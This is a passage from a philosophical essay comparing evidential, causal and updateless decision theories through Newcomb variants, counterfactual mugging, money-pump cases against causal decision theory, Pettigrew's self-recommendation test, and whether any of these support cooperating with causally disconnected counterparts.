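Evidentialists who think that riches do count also face the problem that EDT agents are not always the rich ones. Before his main example, Wells gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which you may look inside the opaque box for free or pay to choose without looking. An EDT agent who looks will take both boxes whatever she sees, since her choice no longer gives her evidence about the contents. Looking is therefore a sign that the box is empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, she expects $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid free information. Wells doesn't count this against EDT, because the predictor is again giving people unequal opportunities.

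His main example, Newcomb Coin Toss, gives everyone the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. You can take the box for free, which gains you $1,000 on average, or buy it for $3,000, which loses you $2,000 on average. A predictor has guessed whether you will buy the box, and has set a light. She turned it on if the box held the cheque and she predicted you would take it for free. She turned it off if the box held the bill and she predicted you would buy it. Otherwise she tossed a coin to set it. You can look at the light before you choose, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

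Suppose the predictor is perfect and an EDT agent sees that the light is on. If she buys the box, it must hold the cheque, because a bill and a prediction of buying would have turned the light off. If she takes it for free, the probability of a cheque is only 2/3. Now suppose that the light is off. If she takes the box for free, it must hold the bill, whereas if she buys it, the probability of a cheque is 1/3. Her expected returns are as follows:

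| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

So the EDT agent buys the box whatever she sees. She can foresee this before looking, and she knows that buying loses $2,000 on average because the coin alone determines the contents. She would rather pay $2,000 not to look and then take the box for free, which loses only $1,000 on average. A CDT agent takes the box for free whether the light is on or off, so she has no reason to avoid looking, and she gains $1,000 on average. Wells argues that the best explanation of this gap is that the CDT agent makes better decisions, and he gives up EDT.

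An evidentialist might say that she loses only because she can't commit in advance. If she could commit to keeping her $2,000 and taking the box for free, EDT would recommend doing so. Wells answers that the CDT agent can't commit in advance either and still does better. Ahmed objected in 2020 that the comparison is unfair, because one agent expects to use EDT at the second stage and the other expects to use CDT, so they start with different evidence. Weatherson replies that agents also start with different evidence in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers expect the opaque box to be full and two-boxers expect it to be empty. If this difference makes the comparison unfair, the original argument for one-boxing fails too.

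The loss is a problem for EDT but not for every acausal theory. A UDT agent follows the policy that looks best before she sees the light. That policy is to keep her money at both stages, so she gains the same $1,000 as the CDT agent.

Weatherson also has an example that Ahmed's objection doesn't touch. A fair coin lands, and only the player sees it. She then says "Up" or "Down", and a demon who hears her guesses how the coin landed. The demon only wants to guess correctly, and before the game he made an almost certainly accurate prediction of what she would say after heads and after tails. Her payoffs are:

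| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she says Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends Up. After tails, the better choice depends on what the demon predicted. If he predicted Up after both results, he learns nothing useful from what she says, so he guesses at random, and Up is worth 34 to her and Down 22. If he predicted Down after tails, he takes Up to mean heads and Down to mean tails, so Up is worth 40 and Down 44. An EDT agent treats her choice as a sign of what he predicted, so she compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and says Down. Over many games she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

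Causal theorists disagree about this case because which option is better depends on what the demon predicted. Weatherson distinguishes four families of causal theory that treat such cases differently. In one family, which includes a theory by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, the agent says Up because its values, 34 and 40, have a larger sum than Down's, 22 and 44. The demon can then only guess at random, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

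Although the EDT agent ends up much poorer, Weatherson doesn't conclude that EDT is false. He replaces the payoff of 400 with x, so that CDT's followers average (108 + x)/4. This is less than the EDT followers' average of 42 whenever x is below 60, so which theory has the richer followers depends on x. But the player can win x only after heads, when both theories recommend Up. The theories disagree only after tails, when x is irrelevant to her decision. Comparing riches shows which theory it would have been best to have from the start, but neither EDT nor CDT recommends choosing on that basis. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't coherently use the argument from success.

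He leaves open whether someone with a different kind of theory could use it. UDT is an obvious candidate, since a UDT agent compares whole policies before the coin lands. She says Up after either result when x is 400, but would say Down after tails if x were below 60.

### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene defends the argument from success in this broader form. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing how well a drug works. A good experiment varies one thing, holds fixed whatever that thing does not influence, and records the results. In decision theory the experiments are imaginary, and we work out their results from the description of the problem. But we have to decide what to vary. If we vary the act in Newcomb's problem and hold the prediction fixed, two-boxers get $1,000 more. If we vary the theory that an agent uses before the predictor examines her, the prediction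 varies too, and agents whose theory recommends one-boxing do far better.

Greene recommends varying the theory and holding everything else equal. The agents who then do best are, he thinks, the most rational. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all keep an agent from getting what she wants, but it would be odd if her rationality did too. He calls a theory built on this idea "success-first", and he takes success to be the best average payout in experiments where the agent's beliefs match the actual chances, she has unlimited computing power, and nobody rewards or punishes her for using a particular theory. If a demon killed everyone who uses CDT, that would be no evidence against CDT, just as poisoning the patients who take a drug would not show that the drug is ineffective. Newcomb's problem meets the last condition because the predictor responds to one-boxing, whatever theory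 leads to it.

EDT does not win these experiments. If both boxes are transparent, EDT and CDT agents take both, so they usually find the larger prize missing. An agent who would take only one box even when she can see the million usually does see a million. In the smoking lesion case, neither the agent's act nor her theory affects the lesion, so a successful theory lets her smoke. Greene wants a theory that handles all these cases, and he finds no existing one entirely satisfactory. Edward McClennen's "resolute" agents stick to their plans, but this doesn't help an agent who hears about the prediction only after it has been made. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" agents follow the strategy they would have chosen from their initial beliefs, before they had any evidence. But if they evaluate strategies causally, the best one depends on whether the prediction has happened yet, and it is hard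 to say how likely an agent with no evidence should think that is. Greene suggests that FDT might solve this problem.

Success-first theories may not support cooperating with distant counterparts, because Greene's experiments measure only what an agent's theory causes. He says that if a predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect it, and the experiment instead tests whatever produced the agent. Similarly, your theory has no effect on a distant counterpart, so an experiment that varies your theory has to hold your counterpart's choice fixed. Agents whose theory recommends refusing to cooperate then do better by 1. On this version of the view, you should take one box in most Newcomb problems but refuse to cooperate with distant counterparts.

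Greene also describes experiments for evidentialists, which hold fixed only what the agent's act gives no evidence about. Cooperators win these experiments by 1.4 to 0.9. But a causal theorist will say that such an experiment measures a correlation rather than what cooperating achieves.

### A bet that CDT agents lose

Any theory does worse than some rival in some problem, since someone could always pay people for using the rival. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) therefore look for a more damaging case, in which CDT agents give away money they could easily have kept.

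A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Whichever box he buys contains the money with probability 0.25, so he should expect to get back only $0.75 for his dollar, and an EDT agent therefore buys nothing.

Before he chooses, a CDT agent assigns probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂ to the seller having predicted that he would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The expected value of buying that box is at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

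Oesterheld and Conitzer then make the loss certain. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other event he can predict and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by turning down both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. They often use Dutch books to argue that an agent is irrational, although Pettigrew and others object to arguments from exploitability.

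The seller needs only a small advantage, so she could profit even if a causalist is right to reply that nobody can predict him this well. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in each box she expects him not to buy. He still values at least one box at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys is worth only 0.45 × 2.10, or about 95 cents, on average. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million. Anyone who knew the code of a deterministic computer program could predict it perfectly.

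He could also choose a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. But ordinary CDT never gives him a reason to prefer tossing the coin, and the seller could watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes if she saw one. Or he could accept the loss and say that an agent's perspective changes over time. A CDT agent already has different preferences about Newcomb's problem before and after the prediction, since he can influence it only beforehand. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday and he can't influence the boxes on either day.

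The more promising replies modify CDT. One is for him to follow on Tuesday the plan he would have committed to on Monday. This avoids the certain loss but does not help when there is only one sale. Another is to consider a range of probabilities and judge each purchase by the least favourable of them. He then buys nothing, because each box is likely to be empty on some reasonable probabilities. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, defends a related reply to a similar case by Jack Spencer and Wells. CDT recommends the risky option there only if the agent is neutral about risk, so a risk-averse causalist can choose the safe one. In the box case he would need to be very cautious about small sums, since by his own calculation he would be refusing at least an even chance of winning $2 rather than losing $1.

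Oesterheld and Conitzer call the case a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, and I expect many undecided people to find it more troubling than Newcomb's problem.

But it gives a refuser little reason to cooperate with distant counterparts. She can repair CDT in any of these ways and still refuse for her original reason. No one is taking money from her, either. If she and her counterpart both refuse, each misses out on 2, but nobody profits.

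### Whether winning can select a theory

These examples raise a more general doubt about whether we can use any idea of winning to choose a theory. Winning might mean never choosing something certain to be worse than an alternative. This is a reasonable demand, but agents with very different beliefs and methods can all meet it. It also can't settle the two-world example, where CDT and EDT agents disagree about whether the table shows that cooperating is certain to be worse.

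Winning might instead mean doing well in the long run. Some methods of learning provably approach the best possible performance if an agent keeps trying strategies and repeating the ones that work, but the agent must be able to see the results and try many times. Or winning might mean having worked well so far. A good record is a reason to trust a method only if whatever made it work before still holds, and, as with induction, we can't establish that from the record alone. Finally, someone might say that a theory wins if it recommends what seems sensible in particular cases, but that judges the theory by intuition rather than performance. If this argument is right, success can guide us only with the help of principles that are not based on performance.

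Critics of this argument have pointed out that hardly anyone thinks avoiding certain losses is enough to settle every choice. Its defenders reply that people often say one-boxing is objectively better because you get more money, and that some of what Yudkowsky and Soares have written about FDT encourages this. The argument seems right about that slogan, but it is less effective against someone who, like Greene, has said what she means by success and gives reasons for measuring it that way.

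Another critic thinks talk of winning draws attention to how an agent's way of choosing can affect which situations she ends up in, which payoff tables leave out. Someone who would leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem rarely finds herself looking at an empty box. This is a good reason to be careful with tables. But to apply this point to the two-world example, the cooperator would have to show that her way of choosing also affects whether she has a cooperative counterpart, and a causal theorist denies that it does.

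### Success in worlds that nobody can observe

In Newcomb's problem, we could at least see how much money people leave with. In the two-world example, you can see what you lose by cooperating but not what your counterpart does. Someone keeping records in your world would find that each cooperator had lost 1 and would find no benefit. This doesn't refute the claim that cooperators do better on average. Wells notes that even in Newcomb's problem we don't need to test the corresponding claim, because it follows from the description of the case. But with real counterparts, we aren't given p and q, and we can't correct our estimates by looking at the results.

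Even if we knew every result, we would still have to decide which agents to compare. We could compare agents in the same situation by matching each cooperator with a refuser whose counterpart acted the same way, and then the refuser always does better by 1. Or we could compare all cooperators with all refusers, and then the cooperators do better by 0.5 on average.

The answer can also depend on which population we use. Suppose that in half of all pairs both agents are generous, and each cooperates with probability 0.9, independently of the other. In the remaining pairs both are stingy, and each cooperates with probability 0.1. Across all pairs, cooperators have a cooperative counterpart 82% of the time and refusers 18% of the time, so cooperators average 1.46 and refusers 0.54. But refusers do better within each group: among the generous, they average 2.7 and cooperators 1.7, and among the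 stingy, they average 0.3 and cooperators −0.7. An EDT agent who knows her own temperament, and knows that her counterpart shares it, should look only at her own group, so she will refuse. Ahmed and Price accept that the choice of population matters. When Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which EDT agents predictably do worse, they objected, among other things, that he had averaged over the wrong population of acts.

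In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2019) looks for a measure that a causalist could accept. He writes a dialogue in which a two-boxer, Chloe, tries to say when her winnings can fairly be compared with those of a one-boxer, Erica. She first tries to give them equal opportunities, but this fails in cases where a predictor responds to whatever each of them does. She then decides that the wealth people create matters, not the wealth they end up with. The wealth an agent creates is the amount she got minus the amount she would have gotten from the other option in the same circumstances. By this measure, cooperators in the two-world example destroy 1 unit each, since they average 1.4 and would have averaged 2.4 by refusing. Refusers create 1 unit each, since they average 0.9 and would have averaged −0.1 by cooperating.

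Chloe's measure can favour the choice that leaves people with less money. In another of Gallow's games, envelope Y always contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 if a 90% reliable predictor expected you to take Y, and nothing otherwise. People who take X average $10, and people who take Y average $20. But those who take X would have averaged only $10 more by taking Y, while those who take Y would have averaged $70 more by taking X. Chloe therefore has to recommend X, even though its takers end up with half as much money. Erica finds this silly, and her reaction is understandable.

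We could also compare policies by imagining someone who programs both you and an exact copy of you. Each of you would get 2 if she made you both cooperate and 0 if she made you both refuse. Even a CDT agent would program cooperation, because her programming would cause both choices. But you are not in her position, and a CDT agent will deny that you may evaluate your policy as if you were choosing for both of you.

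## Whether a decision theory recommends itself

A programmer who controlled both you and your copy would make you both cooperate, but you control at most yourself. You might still be able to choose which decision theory to use from now on. In the two-world example, EDT and CDT each recommended itself to an agent choosing between them. They don't always do this, and some philosophers think that a theory that recommends a different one must be false.

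### Pettigrew's test

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, calls a decision theory self-recommending if its own standards permit choosing it, and self-undermining if they do not. He claims that no self-undermining theory can be correct.

To apply the test, we need a higher-order decision problem in which the options are decision theories. Each state of the world must specify everything that affects how well a theory would serve you: which ordinary decision problem you will face, which ordinary state will obtain, and how you will break a tie if the theory permits both options. A theory's payoff in that state is the utility of the option it would lead you to choose.

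Standard expected utility theory recommends itself. Suppose you are 40% confident that you have illness A and 60% confident that you have illness B. The first medicine is worth 9 to you if you have A and 3 if you have B, while the second is worth 0 if you have A and 10 if you have B. Their expected utilities are 5.4 and 6, so a theory that led you to take the first medicine would give you 0.6 less expected utility. Expected utility theory picks the option with the highest expected utility in every problem, so no rival can have a higher average, however likely you think you are to face each problem.

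Several rival theories do not recommend themselves. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a cautious agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. For example, the agent might value a coin toss between 3 and nothing by squaring the probability of winning, which gives 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, and so prefer a certain 1. In Pettigrew's calculations, this agent expects to do better by her own standard if she uses a somewhat less cautious version of the theory.

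Pettigrew has two arguments for taking failure so seriously. One begins with a complaint about exploitability arguments, such as the one against maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Someone who follows maximin turns down a bet that pays 3 if it rains and takes a certain 1 instead, then turns down a bet that pays 3 if it doesn't rain and takes another certain 1. She ends up with 2, but the two bets together would have paid 3 whatever the weather. Pettigrew replies that this shows only that maximin does badly in one kind of situation. We don't usually throw away a tool for that reason, because it may do well enough elsewhere to make up for it. To find out whether maximin does, we would have to weigh its performance in some situations against its performance in others, and we need a decision theory to do that. Using a rival theory would beg the question against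 maximin, so we should use maximin itself to do the weighing.

This complaint also applies to the example in which CDT agents buy boxes at a loss. The example shows that CDT does badly when a good predictor is selling boxes, but a causalist could ask how often that happens and what she gains from CDT the rest of the time.

Pettigrew's other argument is more direct. If a self-undermining theory is correct, then every option it forbids is irrational, and one of those options is using the theory. But it could hardly be irrational to use a theory that is always right about what is rational, so the theory can't be correct. He assumes that anyone who uses a theory will pick an option it permits, which excludes the case of someone who finds the theory too hard to apply.

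The test can rule out theories, but passing it proves very little. The theory that every option is always permissible recommends itself. So does maximin, because whatever theory you use, you might face a problem in which every option gives you the lowest possible utility. All theories therefore have the same worst case, and maximin permits them all, including itself.

Pettigrew's results also don't apply directly to the dispute about acausal cooperation. Following the statistician Leonard Savage, he assumes that the states of the world are independent of the options. CDT and EDT differ over cases in which the states are causally but not probabilistically independent of the options, so his proof covers neither theory. He leaves both for future work.

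### A predictor who examines you tomorrow

To take that further step with Newcomb's problem, suppose you choose a theory today, a predictor who is right 99% of the time examines you tomorrow, and you face the boxes next week. If you adopt a theory that recommends one-boxing, you can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. If you keep CDT, you can expect 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000. These are causal expected utilities, because your choice today helps to cause the prediction. A CDT agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 to become a one-boxer before the examination.

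Now suppose the predictor examined you yesterday, and let m be the probability that she put the million in the box. A one-boxing theory has an expected value of $1,000,000m and CDT is worth $1,000 more, so a CDT agent will keep CDT.

A CDT agent who could rewrite herself completely would adopt a hybrid, sometimes called "son-of-CDT", rather than ordinary CDT or EDT. The hybrid makes the choices she would benefit from being disposed to make from the moment of rewriting onward. If she rewrites herself on her twentieth birthday, she will afterwards take one box if the predictor relied on a brain scan from when she was 21, and two if the scan was from when she was 15. She will cooperate with a copy made when she was 21, because her rewriting shaped them both and they each get 2 instead of 0. She will not cooperate with a copy made when she was 19.

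Supporters of FDT find this absurd because the two copies may be equally like her, and they see no principled reason why it should matter when a copy was made. But a causalist can say that the date matters because her rewriting can't affect anything that happened before it. The hybrid looks arbitrary mainly to people who already doubt that causation is what matters.

Similarity that develops after the rewriting isn't always enough either. Suppose at 21 she spends a summer with a friend and they come to think alike about voting. Her vote can then be good evidence of how her friend will vote, but she gains nothing from a disposition to cooperate unless that disposition influences her friend. A CDT agent designing her own future character will ignore every correlation that the design does not help to produce.

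CDT recommends against its own use when a predictor is about to examine you. But Pettigrew's direct argument that a self-undermining theory is false is less convincing here than in his own model, where a theory affects your fortunes only through the options you choose. In Newcomb's problem, the theory you use also affects which options you get. A theory could be right about every choice and still leave you worse off, because the predictor offers better options to people who use a different theory.

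Schwarz makes this point about FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which he wrote as a referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and later published. He agrees that we can ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent, but says the answer depends on the environment. If someone punishes FDT agents by offering them only bad and worse options, the engineer should build something else. A theory that tells agents to avoid large losses will fail Pettigrew's test in a world where somebody punishes its users severely enough. If one such failure refuted a theory, we would have to reject nearly every theory worth considering.

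We could ignore worlds in which people respond to the theory itself rather than to what its followers do, as Greene does in his success-first experiments. CDT would still fail, because the predictor responds only to whether people one-box. But we would need a reason to think that a theory's correctness depends on how well it does in the remaining worlds.

### Failing without a predictor

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, had already asked whether CDT and EDT recommend themselves. He used Brian Skyrms's 1982 idea of a "world decision problem", in which an agent chooses one rule for a whole sequence of decisions. Meacham doesn't expect a good theory to recommend itself to everyone. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but will forget this before she can bet on it, might wish that her later self would always bet on heads. Her theory isn't at fault, because the problem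 comes from her forgetting. He therefore considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs properly, keep the same values and follow their theory reliably.

Even for these agents, CDT can fail without any predictor. In one of Meacham's examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses 10 units. Each piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, since no single piece determines whether she takes finitely or infinitely many. So a CDT agent takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Before the offers begin, CDT ranks this below a rule of taking only the first hundred pieces, which is worth almost 1. An EDT agent who regards her choices about different pieces as independent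 has the same problem.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who published this example, didn't blame the theories, because Eve would be fine if she could bind herself in advance to stop. Meacham generalizes their defence into the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. He shows that this principle would help EDT more than CDT. An EDT agent who can bind herself does well even when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, because she commits to taking only one before she sees them. A CDT agent who can bind herself still does badly if the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born, since no commitment could influence it.

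Meacham still rejects the principle. An agent who can bind herself has more options, so she faces a different decision problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't justify a theory's advice in the original one. Omniscience would also help, he says, but we can't excuse a theory's bad results on the grounds that only agents who aren't omniscient suffer them. Lack of binding would be a better excuse if no theory could save Eve without binding, but some can.

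### Counterparts beyond the reach of a commitment

CDT recommended itself in the two-world example because nothing you cause by choosing a theory will ever reach your counterpart. Distant cooperation is like Newcomb's problem with a prediction made before you were born, so the argument that persuades a CDT agent to become a one-boxer doesn't persuade her to cooperate with a distant counterpart.

This conclusion may be premature, because a disposition to cooperate might also affect how people near you treat you. Suppose you have a neighbour who can tell whether you cooperate with people who think like you. If you do, she gives you 3 and you spend 1 on her in return. If you don't, she gives you nothing. The same disposition would lead you to spend 1 on a distant counterpart. Ignoring what your counterpart does, the disposition brings you 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and CDT brings you 0. A CDT agent would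 therefore adopt the disposition and then cooperate with the distant counterpart.

However, she would do better still with a narrower disposition to cooperate only with people who can detect it, which would bring her 2. The argument therefore works only if her character doesn't let her treat neighbours and distant counterparts differently. People may be like that to some extent, since habits of generosity can be hard to switch off. But someone who can describe the difference between the two cases can probably act on it too. If there were three distant counterparts instead of one, the general disposition would leave her with −1, so she would not adopt it.

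Perhaps the commitment could have been made earlier. If your world and your counterpart's had a common past, someone living then might have shaped you both, and she could have had good reason under CDT to make you both cooperative. But you were not there to make that choice. The forum essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of the recommendations of theories like UDT as something like "cooperating with your past self" instead of as results of decision theory. Many people do feel bound by their earlier plans, so this framing makes some strange recommendations easier to accept. It helps much less with distant cooperation, because your past self had no more influence over your counterpart than you have now.

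If we judge commitments by their effects, precommitment arguments carry over to causally disconnected counterparts only when a person can't help treating distant and nearby agents alike. They carry over without this restriction if we judge commitments by what they are evidence for, because an EDT agent who learns that she has committed to cooperating has good news about her counterpart. But this argument is rule-circular, and a refuser can answer it the same way she answers the original argument for cooperating.

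### Where EDT favours another theory

EDT recommends itself in the two-world example only because you learn nothing relevant before you choose. It doesn't recommend itself in counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Once an EDT agent knows that the coin landed tails, she refuses to pay the predictor $100. Paying would show that she is the sort of person who would have won $10,000 after heads, but she already knows that the coin didn't land heads. Before the toss, though, she would have given up to $4,950, the expected value of a policy of paying, to make sure that she would pay if it landed tails.

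As LessWrong notes, both CDT and EDT are dynamically inconsistent in counterfactual mugging: an agent will later reject a plan she would have approved earlier. But CDT approves of the plan only if committing to it can affect the prediction. If Omega's prediction is based on what the agent was like as a child, a CDT agent gains nothing by committing as an adult to pay. An EDT agent would still want to commit before the toss, because the commitment would be evidence of what Omega predicted. The offer also has to be a one-off. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* points out that if Omega were going to repeat it, paying now could improve the agent's chance of winning next time, so even CDT might favour paying.

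Meacham discusses a case by Arntzenius with no imaginary winnings. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether the bet will win. An EDT agent who is told she will win prefers to bet on the Red Sox, because she would win $2 instead of $1. If she is told she will lose, she still prefers the Red Sox, because she would lose $1 instead of $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 over the series, while someone who always bets on the Yankees can expect to gain $7. Before the predictor speaks, EDT itself ranks always betting on the Yankees above always betting on the Red Sox.

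The same thing can happen with distant cooperation. Suppose that an EDT agent's counterpart is her exact copy, and that before either chooses, an infallible oracle tells each what the other will do. Once she has heard the oracle, her own choice gives her no further evidence about her copy's, so she refuses to cooperate whatever she heard. Her copy does the same, and they get 0 each. Before the oracle spoke, she would have preferred to use a theory that cooperates whatever she hears, which would have given them 2 each.

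No oracle like this exists, but information could have the same effect on a smaller scale. An EDT agent cooperates when her choice gives her enough evidence about her counterpart's. If she studied what makes agents like her cooperate, she might learn so much about her counterpart that her own choice would add almost no evidence. If she foresaw this, she would have a reason to commit to cooperating before doing the research, or to skip the research. This is a strange position for someone who wants to defend cooperation by thinking carefully about who her counterparts are.

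### What an updateless agent gains and gives up

A UDT agent doesn't need such commitments. She pays in counterfactual mugging, backs the Yankees in the baseball case, and cooperates in the oracle case whatever she hears. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the forum post that first described UDT, Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI that knows its own code and must turn its memories and sensory data into an output. From that position, it is natural to ask which outputs would be best across all the inputs the algorithm might receive, not just which would be best given the input it has received.

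In one variant of the mugging, Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who pays under both results always ends up $9,900 richer, and someone who refuses under both always gets nothing, so nobody can object that the payer simply lost a bet. The variant counts against CDT more clearly than against EDT, because paying after heads can be evidence that you would have paid after tails, and an EDT agent who isn't already sure about that may pay.

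UDT's stability is less impressive than it looks. The theory recommends whichever policy seems best from the prior, so it could hardly recommend a different one when you choose a policy from the prior. One critic said for this reason that UDT achieves this kind of consistency almost by definition. Pettigrew's point also applies here: passing a test is weak evidence for a theory whose definition more or less guarantees that it will pass.

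The drawback is that a UDT agent who pays after tails is acting on probabilities she no longer believes. Some people who find UDT attractive explain this by saying that most of us change what we care about when we learn how the coin landed. Before the toss we care about both possible worlds, and afterwards only about the one we are in, whereas a UDT agent keeps caring about both. But this explanation makes the theory seem less compulsory, since it isn't obviously wrong to stop caring about a world you know is not real.

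Her decision also depends on which earlier beliefs count. If h is the probability of heads on her prior, paying is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive only if h is greater than 1/101. For a fair coin, h is 1/2, well above that threshold. But if Omega's offer depended on some fact of arithmetic or physics that she now knows, it may not be obvious how likely that fact was before she knew anything.

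Meacham faces the same problem with his own proposal, cohesive decision theory, which recommends the act that the agent would have wanted to bind herself to from the start. He values a comprehensive strategy CS, meaning a rule that assigns an act to every decision problem, by

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w given CS) × iu(w)

where w ranges over possible worlds, ic is the agent's initial probability function and iu gives her initial utilities. "Given" can have an evidential or a causal reading. Meacham admits that it would be arbitrary to use whatever beliefs she happened to have first. He prefers the beliefs that she ought to have if she had no evidence at all, although philosophers disagree about whether there is only one reasonable set of them. When people object that she should do what seems reasonable on her current beliefs, he replies that they are assuming the standard theory of what is reasonable.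 That seems fair, but it also means that neither side has an argument the other must accept.

Choosing a strategy from the start doesn't make an agent cooperate with distant counterparts. On the causal reading, your strategy has no effect on your counterpart, so cohesive decision theory recommends refusing. Meacham also sketches a "global" version that aims at coordination between different agents. It evaluates plans that assign a strategy to every possible agent, and it recommends doing your part in the best plan. But you rank the plans by your own utilities, and in the two-world example the best plan for you, worth 3, is the one in which your counterpart cooperates and you refuse. Your counterpart ranks the plans by her own utilities, so she will also refuse. The global version would recommend cooperating if we considered only plans that treat similar agents alike, but that restriction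 would presuppose the superrational idea that the global version was supposed to support.

### From a good disposition to a rational act

Even if having a disposition benefits an agent, we still need to know whether it is rational to act on it when the act itself leaves the agent worse off.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that choices which express a rational disposition are themselves rational. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared "straightforward maximisers", who always do what is best for them, with "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate, even when they could gain by cheating. If people can often tell the two apart, they will exclude straightforward maximisers from many profitable arrangements, so Gauthier concluded that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser. In a 1994 article he added a stricter condition, that an agent should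 stick to a plan only if she expects to do better by following it than if she had never adopted it. This lets her keep a promise that has already won her someone's help, but not carry out a threat that has failed to deter anyone. She would seemingly also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging after tails, because by then a plan to pay can only leave her $100 worse off.

Gauthier's argument gives someone who refuses to cooperate with distant counterparts no reason to start. Constrained maximisers do better because other people notice their disposition and treat them accordingly, which a distant counterpart cannot do.

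Derek Parfit denied that an act must be rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire. In his example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Parfit held that taking the drug was rational but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. He called a theory self-effacing if, by its own standards, people should stop believing it and believe something else. He argued that being self-effacing would not show a theory to be false, because a true belief can be harmful to have.

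Schwarz takes a similar view of FDT. He accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives in a world like ours if they followed it, but he isn't persuaded that its advice is right. He also points out that agents can cooperate without following FDT. If each of two twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma cares as much about the other's prison sentence as about her own, CDT recommends that both stay silent. In the two-world example, a CDT agent who values her counterpart's 3 units as much as her own will give up 1 to provide them, even if her choice isn't evidence of anything. But this gives no reason to care about a counterpart in this way to someone who doesn't already.

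A long online discussion has framed this dispute more precisely as a conflict between two principles. According to "No Self-Effacement", if the correct criterion of rightness favors committing to a procedure, the choices that procedure recommends are also rational. According to "Don't Make Things Worse", a decision that will definitely make things worse is never rational. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and that the 99% accurate predictor will examine you tomorrow. It seems rational to commit now to taking only one box, whatever you see. No Self-Effacement then implies that it will be rational to leave the other box behind. But you will see what both boxes contain, so leaving that box will definitely cost you $1,000, and Don't Make Things Worse implies that doing so will be irrational.

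In *Realism and rationality*, Garfinkel (2019) asks whether people who deny that there are objective facts about what we should do can sensibly argue about which decision theory is correct. Discussing the two principles, he defends Don't Make Things Worse, which seems much more obvious to him than No Self-Effacement. He sees nothing odd in rationally committing yourself to behave irrationally later. He compares CDT with utilitarianism. Many people think that trying to maximise happiness directly would produce less of it, partly because others react badly to people who reason that way, but few consider this a decisive objection to utilitarianism as a standard of right action.

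His opponents pointed out that Don't Make Things Worse sounds just as plausible in other forms, such as "a rational person would not make a decision that definitely makes things worse." A CDT agent who turns herself into a one-boxer becomes a person who makes such decisions. If our intuition is about rational people as well as rational acts, it only partly supports CDT. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't favour UDT, whose followers also make decisions that definitely make things worse.

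Another participant suggested that no criterion may have every property we want, just as no voting system does, and that there may then be nothing left to argue about. Garfinkel preferred to give up one of the properties and keep believing that some criterion is correct. He conceded that he had only his intuitions as a basis for choosing which property to give up, and his opponents had no neutral argument either.

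Even if No Self-Effacement is true, it doesn't lead to cooperation with distant counterparts. Suppose a refuser accepts it and gives up CDT because CDT recommends one-boxing dispositions to people whom a predictor will examine later. She can replace CDT with a criterion on which an act is rational if it belongs to the policy that would have had the best effects if she had adopted it at the start of her life. By this criterion, she should take one box when the predictor examined her as an adult, and she was right to have been a one-boxer all along. She should also refuse in the two-world example, because no policy she could have started life with would have affected her counterpart.

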